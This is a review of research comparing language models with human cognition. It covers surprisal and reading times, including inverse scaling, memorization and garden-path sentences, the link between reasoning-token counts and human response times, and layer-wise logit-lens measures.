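Early studies generally found that models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. These studies, published between 2018 and 2021, compared n-gram models, which count short sequences of words, with several kinds of neural network. They measured prediction by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits (lower is better), and fit by the log-likelihood gain on reading times.

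Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite among larger models. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The human reading times came from the Natural Stories corpus, for which 181 people read ten stories at their own pace, and the Dundee corpus, for which ten people read 67 newspaper editorials in front of an eye tracker. The main analysis used 384,905 reading times from Natural Stories and 98,115 from Dundee.

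On both corpora, the smallest model in every family fitted reading times best, and the fit worsened with each increase in size. This trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and corpus. The exception was GPT-2 on Natural Stories (p = 0.07).

Oh and Schuler traced the larger models' errors mainly to names, other nouns and adjectives, where the models predicted too little slowing. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, but people take longer to read a famous name than a common noun such as "singer". The largest model's average surprisal on these groups of words was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, compared with under 1 bit for modal verbs such as "might". Because the larger models' surprisals are lower overall, the regression assigns more reading time to each bit, so it predicts too much slowing on modals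 and conjunctions, whose surprisal has hardly fallen.

Bigger models had usually also been trained on more text, so either size or the amount of training text could have been the cause. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the two effects using Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, and their developers saved copies during training. Most fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, at around 300 billion tokens, the larger models fitted reading times worse than the smaller ones.

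A second experiment used eight smaller models, the largest being the size of the smallest Pythia. Below a certain size (two layers, with vectors of 192 numbers), the fit to reading times became worse again, apparently because the models were too small to learn what readers expect. The early studies had therefore sampled the part of the curve where fit improves with model size, and the later ones the part where it declines. The exact position of the peak is less certain because the regressions left out word frequency, and adding it could move the peak.

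The test stories might also have been in the larger models' training data. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found the same decline in models whose training text hardly overlapped with the reading corpora, which rules out such exposure as the main cause. Despite this decline, surprisal remains a useful predictor of reading times. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites support for it from eleven languages and, in English, from more than 2.2 million data points.

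### Too much knowledge and too good a memory

Oh and Linzen argue that current models have become too good at predicting text to stand in for human readers. They attribute this partly to the amount of training data. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Much of that text, such as Wikipedia, is also unusually full of facts.

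Long-term memory can also make a model's predictions differ from a reader's. Models can memorize a passage after a handful of exposures, and researchers have extracted long stretches of training text from them word for word. Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where the next word is "Tupelo". Many readers never knew this or have forgotten it, and they would find any plausible city about equally likely. A large model puts much of its probability on "Tupelo", so its surprisal there is too low for an average reader. The same should happen with idioms and with famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which models, unlike most people, can continue accurately.

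The evidence for this step is indirect. The errors on names and the better fit after less training are both consistent with it. So is an experiment in which some training on biology and physics textbooks improved a model's predictions for readers who knew the subject, but too much training made them worse. However, limiting the training data changes many things about a model besides which facts it learns.

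Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks that process each word by taking a weighted average of their representations of the earlier words, an operation called attention. Attention can draw on a word from thousands of words back as exactly as on the previous one, whereas people forget the exact wording of a text within a few sentences.

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, compared how well people and GPT-2 predict the next word when a passage is repeated. They showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, one word at a time, and repeated each passage up to three times. At intervals the participants had to type the next word. On one passage, the accuracy of people and of GPT-2 correlated across words at 0.87 on the first showing, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little with each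 repetition, but GPT-2 was almost perfect from the second showing on. Some of the fall in the correlation is a ceiling effect, because GPT-2's accuracy varied little across words once it was almost perfect, so the gap in accuracy is firmer evidence that people and GPT-2 differ.

Vaidya and colleagues also traced the copying to some of GPT-2's attention heads. Each layer of a Transformer contains several heads, which apply attention in parallel with different weights. From the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onwards, some heads located the previous occurrence of the current word and picked up the word that had followed it.

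### Sentences built to be difficult

Ordinary text contains few really hard sentences, so psychologists write some that cause trouble at a known point. One kind is the garden-path sentence, which leads readers to a wrong interpretation:

- The girl fed the lamb remained calm.
- The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm.

In the first version, most readers assume that the girl is feeding the lamb, until "remained" makes this impossible. The sentence means that someone has served her lamb. The second version prevents the mistake. The difference in reading time at "remained" and the next two words is a condition effect, and it measures how much the mistake slows readers down.

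Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, collected self-paced reading times for such sentences from 2,000 people. The misleading version of this construction slowed readers by more than 300 milliseconds. GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher in that version, which correctly predicts slower reading. But each extra bit adds roughly 2 milliseconds in ordinary sentences, so the predicted slowdown is about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

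GPT-2's surprisals also got the order of difficulty wrong, so multiplying the model's predictions by 40 would not have corrected them. People slowed down most on "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", less on "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", and least on "The girl found the lamb remained calm". The surprisals predicted the most slowing on the "attacked" sentence. An earlier version of the study, *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (2023), adds that surprisal also failed to predict which individual sentences were hardest.

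Eye tracking has since shown that people spend most of the extra reading time that models fail to predict on rereading. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the experiment, describes it in *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*. When readers carried on past the critical word, models predicted the length of their pause well. But in the ambiguous sentences, people were 92 per cent more likely to look back from the critical word and 102 per cent more likely to look back from the next one, while the largest increases that any model predicted were 8 and 21 per cent. People spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading, and the highest prediction was 29 milliseconds.

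Oh and Linzen suggest that models have little trouble with these sentences because they can keep several interpretations open at once. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, by Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, provides the strongest evidence against this idea. They trained 20 models that predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words, and varied how many structures the models carried forward, from 1 to 1,000. The predicted slowdown was largest with between 2 and 10 structures, but it was still far smaller than the slowdown in human readers. It stayed too small even when they removed every structure compatible with the correct reading, which left the model committed to the wrong one.

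Timkey and his co-authors conclude that readers who have been misled do extra work to rebuild the sentence, and that surprisal doesn't account for this work. Their models also fitted ordinary sentences better with more structures, up to about 25, so no single limit suited both ordinary and misleading sentences. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) had already tried giving unexpected grammar a separate weight, but the predicted slowdown was also too small.

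Oh and Linzen summarize two other tests, both concerning interference in memory. In the first, people reading "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" struggle to work out that the rat did the eating, and they slow down at the main verb, "ate". Model surprisal does not rise enough there to account for this slowdown. The mismatch shrinks when researchers reduce the influence of common words, which people are less likely to retain. The second test uses agreement errors. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because the singular noun "table" stands next to the verb. Transformers make this mistake much less often, though *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that a distracting noun lowers GPT-2's surprisal at an ungrammatical verb.

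### Giving a model a worse memory

If models remember too much, weakening their memory should make them more like people. The simplest way is to stop training early, and the Pythia results suggest that this works. Several groups have instead changed how a model uses the preceding text, with conflicting results.

Clark and colleagues tested ALiBi, which reduces attention to earlier words in proportion to their distance, more steeply in some attention heads than in others. They used reading data from six corpora and a small Transformer trained on about two billion tokens. Adding ALiBi after training made the overall fit worse, but including it from the start of training improved the log-likelihood by more than 400 over the unmodified model. That gain is spread over about 732,000 measurements, so it makes each one only about 0.05 per cent more likely on average. A different recency bias, which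 had helped in an earlier study of GPT-2, did not generally help here.

Thamma and Heilbron (2025) got the reverse result in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, using a design closer to human memory. Their models kept the last few words perfectly and then forgot at a single fixed rate, following a curve from research on human forgetting. They trained ten pairs of models, with the two models in each pair identical apart from the forgetting, on 10 million words of mostly child-appropriate language and speech, and repeated the experiment with 100 million.

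The forgetful models predicted text slightly better and scored 1.0 and 2.3 percentage points higher on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. But they fit reading times worse in all four comparisons. On Natural Stories, the log-likelihood gain fell by 176 for the models trained on less text and by 98 for those trained on more. On Dundee, it fell by 17 and 18, respectively.

Thamma and Heilbron attribute their disagreement with Clark and colleagues to the form of the bias. ALiBi combines several rates of forgetting, some slow enough to retain words from much further back than human working memory does. If they are right, ALiBi improved the fit but is the less realistic model of forgetting.

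Vaidya and colleagues fitted a recency bias to people's answers on one repeated passage and tested it on the others. Adding the bias to GPT-2's sixth layer brought the model closer to people on the repeated showings. The correlation fell slightly on the first showing, where the model and people had agreed well. The model also became worse at predicting other text.

### Training on reading times

A more direct method is to train the model on the human data. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 to reduce the error of a regression that predicts reading times from surprisal. A penalty kept the models' predictions from moving too far from the original ones. The fit improved on held-out eye-tracking data, but the models got worse at predicting ordinary text and at other language tasks. The trade-off between predicting text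 and predicting reading times therefore also appears when researchers train models to fit human data.

Yoshida and colleagues applied this method to Huang and colleagues' garden-path sentences. They tested each model on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical words had not appeared in its training set. The table gives the share of the human slowdown at the word after "remained" that GPT-2 small predicted.

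| Sentence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | 15% | 73% |

The trained model also ranked the three constructions in the same order of difficulty as people do, and it fitted ordinary reading times better than before. Some of the learning carried over between constructions. A model trained only on sentences of the "fed" type predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds on the "found" type, up from 9.6. Text prediction again got worse, with perplexity on Natural Stories rising from 53 to 80.

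Yoshida and colleagues checked whether the method could produce just any pattern by trying it on one that most psychologists attribute to memory. Readers take longer over "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". Untrained models predict the opposite, because the verb is easier to guess once the senator has appeared. After training, the best model captured only 22 per cent of the human difference, and in most cases the fit to ordinary text became worse. This suggests that the method cannot produce just any pattern, though the training data contained at most 24 pairs of sentences, and more might have produced a closer match.

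### What remains disputed

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the retrained models. Huang and colleagues took the failure of every model then available as evidence that surprisal alone doesn't explain garden-path difficulty. Yoshida and colleagues have since built a model whose surprisal accounts for most of that difficulty, so the argument no longer holds as it stood. But their model learned its probabilities partly from the slowdowns it was meant to explain, which makes it poor evidence that readers slow down because they find the word improbable. Yoshida and colleagues themselves warn that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute if any training procedure is allowed, a problem Cotterell also raises in objecting that the theory is tautological. Among other remedies, Yoshida and colleagues suggest restricting the theory to models trained on about as much natural text as a person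 encounters, but no such model has yet reproduced the full garden-path slowdown.

It is also unsettled whether memorization explains why larger models fit reading times worse. Thamma and Heilbron's models were trained on no more text than a child encounters, so an excess of training data cannot explain why the better predictors among them fit worse. The fit worsened mostly on rare words, as the memory account predicts. But memorization should also make rare words too easy for the model to predict, so that it underestimates how much readers slow down on them, and Thamma and Heilbron found no sign of that. There is probably more than one reason why models that predict text better can predict reading times worse.

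*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes instead that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics about short sequences of words, and that large models move away from these statistics as they learn far more complicated regularities. The paper reports that the better a model predicts text, the more a regression of reading times improves when the frequencies of single words and word pairs are added. Oh and Linzen consider n-gram models too limited to describe human prediction, because readers are sensitive to much longer contexts. Both views could be right if long contexts matter at relatively few words, since those words would have little effect on a measure averaged over a whole corpus.

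Part of the problem may also be which layer of the model researchers measure. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence that probabilities from a model's inner layers can fit reading times better than those from its last layer, with shallow layers suiting ordinary reading and deeper ones suiting difficult grammar. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese, raises the possibility that the kind of text matters too.

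Most of these accounts rest on texts that were not chosen to test memory. For this reason, Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary and propose two kinds of experiment. In one, people would read sentences about real facts and then answer questions about which facts they already knew. If the long-term memory explanation is right, a large model should fit the reading times of people who knew that Elvis was born in Tupelo much better than those of people who did not. In the other, people would read passages that require them to recall a list or a character's name, and researchers would vary the length of the list and the amount of text between the first mention and the recall.

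## The length of a model's reasoning and human response times

Surprisal predicts delays of a fraction of a second on single words. A logic problem can take a person a minute, and researchers study thinking on that scale using a proposed link between the number of reasoning tokens a model produces and human response times.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. Their preprint covered four kinds of reasoning, and the final version, in PNAS, covered seven tasks. Two were arithmetic tasks, one with problems written in digits and the other with problems written in words. The others were syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, inferring relations (if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C), intuitive judgements about short everyday scenarios, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle,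 pairs of coloured grids show a transformation that the solver must work out and apply to a new grid.

According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, De Varda and colleagues timed people to the millisecond but counted reasoning tokens for the models, because a model's speed depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to right answers. They repeated the analysis with five other reasoning models whose developers publish the parameters.

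The amount of human data varied widely between tasks. Sixty people solved the 168 arithmetic problems, but only 24 solved the 32 syllogisms. The human times for the ARC puzzles, the relational problems and the intuitive judgements came from existing datasets. The ARC dataset has 4,091 attempts at 400 puzzles.

De Varda and colleagues correlated the average human time on each problem with the number of tokens R1 wrote on it, separately for each of seven tasks. These correlations ranged from roughly 0.3 to almost 0.9 and averaged 0.57. They then averaged the times and the token counts over all the problems in each task, and across the seven tasks these averages had a correlation of 0.97. Human times and R1's token counts were both lowest for arithmetic and highest for the ARC puzzles.

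The correlation across tasks can be far higher than the correlation within them because averaging removes most of the disagreement about individual problems. Suppose people need 5 seconds for a typical problem in the easiest task and 100 seconds in the hardest, and that times within a task typically differ from its average by about 30 per cent. With 84 problems in a task, the random error in its average is about 30/√84, or 3 per cent, which is tiny compared with a twentyfold difference between tasks. A model could rank the problems within every task at random and still correlate almost perfectly with people across tasks, provided it wrote little on arithmetic and a lot on ARC puzzles.

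Seven tasks can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But the tasks differ in more than the reasoning they require. Some have more text to read, and a person's response time on an ARC puzzle includes the time spent building the answer on a grid. The within-task correlation, which is moderate, is better evidence that the same problems are demanding for a model and for people.

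### Three letters and three replies

PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that the correlation would matter only if the tokens contributed to solving the problems. They varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, across five conditions, including one with no written reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. They also tested 12 arithmetic problems with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit problems, but the model wrote about as many tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues suspect that developers train these models on examples in which harder problems have longer worked solutions, and that the models reproduce this pattern without doing more computation.

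De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning traces are linked to accuracy and that their length follows the main things that make a problem complex. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested the second claim with the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS. They compared addition with subtraction, sums that need carrying with sums that don't, two numbers with three, and one digit with two, using problems in digits and in words at three effort settings. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This included all but one of the comparisons between one and two digits, where Vankov's group had found no difference on their smaller set.

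Those 48 comparisons are closer to 16 independent ones, because the three settings produced traces of nearly the same length. Still, carrying reliably slowed people when the numbers were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same difference. This is hard to explain by a general habit of writing more on problems that look harder.

The accuracy result is harder to dismiss. Reasoning models already solve every arithmetic problem in the set, so extra reasoning could not have helped there. Removing the reasoning could still have lowered accuracy, but on most tasks it hardly did. GPT-OSS-120B evidently did not need its written steps for most of these answers, regardless of what their length correlates with.

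Yueqing Hu, the first author of the effort study, suggested in one of the critical letters that the written steps may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next but doesn't faithfully record its computation. De Varda and colleagues accept much of this. De Varda told MIT News that the traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't linguistic. They reply to Hu that a trace's length can track how much thinking a problem requires even if its content is unfaithful, and that people's spoken accounts of their own reasoning are imperfect too.

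This is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but if only the length of a model's trace counts, the trace is evidence only of relative complexity, as a response time is. It is then not evidence of intermediate states, as Newell and Simon's think-aloud records were.

The third critic, Dujmović, used an analogy between a bird and a car to argue that matching profiles do not show a shared mechanism. The times needed to walk and to drive to ten different towns would also correlate closely, since both depend on distance. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is still a regularity worth explaining. They describe it at what they call the rational level, which concerns how a system with limited resources should divide its effort, and they do not claim that people and models use the same algorithm. On this view, the correlation arises because some problems require more work from any solver.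 This claim is more modest than the original paper's "strong alignment with human reasoning behavior", and the letters contain no reason to reject it.

### Changing the effort setting and the training

If the match depends on a model's reasoning effort, raising or lowering that effort should change it. Hu and Wang tested this on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles because they depend heavily on vision. They considered three possibilities: more effort might bring the model closer to people, a medium amount might be best, or effort might make no difference.

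The correlation between reasoning length and human response times hardly changed with reasoning effort. On a transformed scale, the average correlation within tasks was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Across tasks it was 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. Hu and Wang also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. The hypothesis of no difference between effort levels fit a little over twice as well as the hypothesis of a difference, short of the 3 to 1 ratio that researchers usually require for even moderate evidence.

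A bigger problem is that the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, token counts at high and low effort were practically identical, and on the other tasks the change was small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang had stated that a stable correlation would be uninformative if this happened. They nevertheless interpret the result as showing that the setting acts as an upper limit on length and that training has already fixed how much a model writes on each kind of problem. That may be right, but the experiment cannot show that the match with human response times survives a change of effort, because the models' output changed so little. This also weakens their reply to Dujmović that a coincidental correlation would not have stayed the same under an intervention.

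Changing the training had a much larger effect. Developers commonly make cheaper reasoning models by distillation, in which they train a "student" model to reproduce the reasoning that a "teacher" model has written. A study by Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), which Hu and Wang summarize, found that the students still wrote in the teachers' extended style, but the length of their reasoning had an average correlation of 0.34 with human response times, compared with 0.64 for teachers trained by reinforcement learning.

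Vankov and colleagues proposed that models simply learned from long worked examples to write more on hard problems. If so, the distilled models, which were trained on exactly such examples, should have matched people about as well as their teachers did, but they kept only about half of the correlation. Their correlation of 0.34 is still well above zero, so copying may account for part of the match. Distilled models are also usually smaller than their teachers, and different problems may be hard for a weaker model. A cleaner test would train two copies of one base model, one with reinforcement learning and one without it.

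### Explanations, moderation decisions and invented words

The wording of a formal problem partly reveals its difficulty. A syllogism with "some" and "not" tends to be harder than one that uses only "all", and a model could learn to write more whenever those words appear. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used abductive problems, which involve choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and the performers later have to make something look like part of the act. Participants decided whether this was because Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or because his phone had rung during a performance.

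Arthur timed 120 people on 160 such items, 40 each. Longer items took longer to read, and length alone correlated with response time at 0.67, so Arthur removed the part of both the times and the token counts that length could predict and correlated what was left. The correlation was positive for all seven reasoning models, ranging from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, with R1 at 0.33. Averaging the models' token counts gave 0.42, about the same as the 0.43 that de Varda and colleagues found for syllogisms. The best model accounted for about 35 per cent of the explainable variation in human times, given the noise ceiling.

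DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model from which R1 was built, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. This was the lowest figure, but it did not differ significantly from R1's, so the data do not establish that special training in reasoning produces the match on this task. Arthur suggests that everyday stories are familiar enough for V3 to handle without such training.

People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People averaged 82.5 per cent on the items R1 got right and 47.8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were not reciting memorized answers. The overlap could also come from items with doubtful answer keys, since writers produced the wrong explanations by making small changes to right ones, and a filter then kept the pairs that were hardest to tell apart.

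Most of these experiments run a model once per problem, with the random element in its choice of words switched off. When Arthur switched it back on and averaged 25 runs, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. R1's correlation also rose when averaged over ten runs, but too little to be reliable. Single-run figures, including those in the original paper, may therefore understate the correlation.

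In the second result, GPT-OSS-20B got 69 per cent of the hardest third of the items right at high reasoning effort and 54 per cent at low effort. Effort made no reliable difference on the easiest third. So reasoning effort can matter to accuracy when the problems are hard enough, which Vankov and colleagues' tasks mostly were not. The correlation between reasoning length and human response times was about the same at both settings, 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high.

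Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, studied decisions that have no right answer. He showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs, and six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs. Davidson set the difficulty in advance by varying the offensive language. The choice is easy if only one post contains a serious slur, but if both contain the same slur or neither contains any, one has to weigh other things, such as the topic and the replies. When the offensive language was the same in both posts, people took 31 per cent longer and the models' reasoning was between 51 and 306 per cent longer.

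For single decisions, the correlation between a person's response time and a model's token count was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose as Davidson averaged over larger groups of similar pairs.

| Pairs grouped by | Groups | Correlation with the six models | Human noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
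| Slurs only | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

This resembles the contrast between 0.57 and 0.97 in the original study, and a check by Davidson helps to explain it. When he put the pairs into random groups of the same sizes and averaged again, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Random grouping evens out the real differences in difficulty along with the noise, so the correlation rises only when the groups differ in something that makes the decision hard. A high correlation between averages is therefore real, but it applies to kinds of problem and does little to predict how long a particular person will take over a particular pair.

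The moderation task also makes the explanation from training examples somewhat less likely, because the posts share one format and do not resemble the mathematics and coding problems on which developers usually train reasoning. Davidson allows that models may have learned a general tendency to write more about close comparisons. That would not matter for his practical purpose of finding cases that need a human reviewer. Models picked the same post as the human participant in 75 to 95 per cent of the pairs they had reasoned about least, but in only 51 to 63 per cent of those they had reasoned about most.

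The match largely disappeared when Italian speakers judged made-up words. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used two existing experiments with 60 participants each. In one, people saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two made-up words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw a made-up word and chose between two real ones. People do this partly by using word fragments that tend to go with certain meanings.

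Chen and colleagues gave both experiments to R1 and to OpenAI's o4-mini, each with two versions of the prompt, which gave eight correlations between tokens and human times. Only one was statistically significant, at 0.28 for o4-mini. With eight independent tests, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold by luck. For R1, the four correlations were −0.10, 0.21, 0.02 and −0.05. Each experiment had only 50 items, so a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and several of the values Arthur found for abductive reasoning would have been hard to detect. But R1's four correlations average 0.02, which suggests that the small sample does not fully explain why they were not significant.

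The models' choices also differed from people's. When both options were made-up words, neither reasoning model agreed with individual participants significantly more often than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because of how the models divide text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits *mesetta* into "mes" and "etta", and "etta" is a real Italian diminutive ending. It splits *silargloipe* into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which corresponds to a meaningful piece of Italian. The shortage of Italian in the training data may also be responsible. Either way, the result fits the modest version of de Varda and colleagues' claim. If effort depends on what a problem demands, people and models should agree only when they work from the same information, and here they apparently did not.

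### Successful and failed attempts at the same problem

All of these correlations compare one problem with another, so they do not show what a person or a model does after running into difficulty. One solver might give up quickly on a hard puzzle while another writes pages and still gets it wrong, yet both could take longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, separates two things that the correlations combine. Difficulty registration is whether a solver does more work on harder problems. Deliberation allocation is how the solver distributes further work once a problem proves hard.

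Wang reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data for the ARC puzzles, the intuitive judgements and the relational problems, using six reasoning models. The models got all the arithmetic right, so there were no failures to study there. On the ARC puzzles, the models tended to use more tokens on problems that took people longer, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between token counts and human times was between 0.16 and 0.30 in the five models with enough data. For DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, it was −0.05.

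The simplest way to study allocation is to compare the average length of right and wrong attempts. On the ARC puzzles, the models' wrong attempts were much longer than their right ones, by 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations in the four models with the most data. For people, the difference was close to zero. But hard puzzles take longer and also produce more failures, so wrong attempts would be longer on average even if right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle were equally long.

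Wang removes the difference between puzzles with a regression that includes item fixed effects:

log(duration) = α + β · correct + β_LRM · correct · model + agent + item + error

Duration is measured in seconds for people and in reasoning tokens for models. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for a model's attempt and 0 for a person's. The agent term accounts for the average duration of each model, and of people as a group. The item term accounts for the average duration of each puzzle, so a puzzle that takes everyone twice as long does not affect the comparison. With both terms included, β shows whether people's right attempts at a puzzle are longer or shorter than wrong attempts at the same puzzle. β + β_LRM shows the same for models, so β_LRM is the difference between models and people.

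On the ARC puzzles, β_LRM was −0.66 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). Because durations are in logarithms, this means that the ratio of the duration of right attempts to that of wrong attempts was e^(−0.66), or about 0.52, times as large for models as for people. When Wang fitted the two groups separately, people's successful attempts were about 27 per cent longer than their failures on the same puzzle, while the models' failures were about 31 per cent longer than their successes. The table gives the estimates for all three tasks.

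| Task | People, fitted alone | Models, fitted alone | Difference in the joint fit (β_LRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive judgements | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational problems | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

The intuitive judgements follow the ARC pattern, but the relational problems do not. The human estimate for the intuitive judgements is not significant by itself. On the relational problems, a fit to the models alone showed that they took longer over the problems they got right, as people did. In the joint fit, the models' estimate changed sign, to −0.50, which produced the largest difference of the three.

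The reversal comes from the item terms. Only 348 of the 13,888 observations in the joint fit are from models, so the baseline for each problem is almost entirely human. If a problem is unusually hard for models, this baseline does not capture that, and the extra length is counted as an effect of being wrong. Each model also made only 5 to 8 errors on these problems, so a few awkward items could decide the result. The figure of −0.97 is therefore the least trustworthy of the three. The same imbalance probably enlarges the ARC estimate a little, since the separate fits there differ by only 0.51, but both methods agree on the direction.

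Wang's title suggests that people give up, and records of the ARC attempts offer some support. Participants built their answers by editing a grid. Among the failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early and others worked hard without success. Controlling for the number of edits reduced the human effect from 0.24 to about 0.13. Some of the extra time in successful attempts may be the time it takes to fill in a complete answer, which people who give up do not do. The model's reasoning token count excludes the time spent writing the answer, because it stops before the answer begins.

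The models' failed attempts also differed in wording from successful attempts of the same length. The failed attempts contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", on the ARC puzzles, and more repeated wording on the relational problems. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more when it was wrong on the relational problems, so this tendency is not limited to models trained to reason.

The data cannot show that any individual person or model behaves this way. Each model attempted each problem only once, so a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem come from two different models. The human records do not identify participants, and each comparison is also mostly between different people. Careful participants may both take longer and succeed more often, so the human pattern may reflect who was answering as well as when people decide to stop.

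Wang offers an explanation in terms of the value of further work. A solver who behaves rationally should continue as long as

E[V(next state) − V(current state)] > κ

where V is the value of the best answer available at that point and κ is the cost of another step. People may stop because they see little chance of progress, or because their time is worth more to them than the answer. A model may continue because its training has taught it to treat another step as promising, or has rewarded long answers for their own sake. To tell these apart, Wang proposes giving a model the same problem many times with randomly assigned limits on its reasoning tokens. If accuracy rises with the limit, long failures are the price of a policy that pays off on average. If accuracy levels off while the text keeps growing, the additional tokens contribute little to the answer, which is what Vankov and colleagues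 suspected.

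## Processing inside the model and human hesitation

A model that writes no intermediate steps still computes its answer gradually, through a fixed series of layers. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) asked whether this layer-by-layer computation can predict human hesitation. Someone trying to name the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before settling on Springfield. If a model's middle layers also favour Chicago and its later layers favour Springfield, the sequence of layers might correspond to the stages of the person's thinking over time. This comparison concerns the computation of a single token, unlike counts of reasoning tokens, which measure the length of a written solution.

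### Reading an answer from an unfinished calculation

Each layer of a Transformer adds something to a token's vector, and after the last layer a final step turns the vector into next-token probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies this final step early, to the vector h_ℓ that the model has reached after layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(norm(h_ℓ) · W)

Here norm rescales the vector, W converts it into one number for every token (the token's logit), and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

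Hu and colleagues followed four quantities from layer to layer. Uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many tokens:

H_ℓ = −Σ p_ℓ(v) log p_ℓ(v)

The sum runs over every token v. Confidence is the log probability of the correct answer or, in another version, 1 divided by its rank among all tokens. Relative confidence compares the correct answer with the tempting wrong one, and is negative while the wrong one leads:

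Δ_ℓ = log p_ℓ(correct) − log p_ℓ(tempting)

Boost concerns only what layer ℓ adds to the vector. If that addition, put through the lens by itself, gives a logit of *a* to the correct answer and *b* to the tempting one, then:

boost_ℓ = [(a − b) + (|a| − |b|)] / √2

A layer with a = 3 and b = 1 has a boost of 2.8. A layer with a = −1 and b = −3 favours the correct answer by the same margin, but only because it pushes the other answer down more, and its boost is 0.

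Each quantity forms a curve across the layers. The area under the curve reflects both how strong a preference is and how long it lasts. The layer where the curve changes most (or, for boost, where it is highest) indicates when the preference forms.

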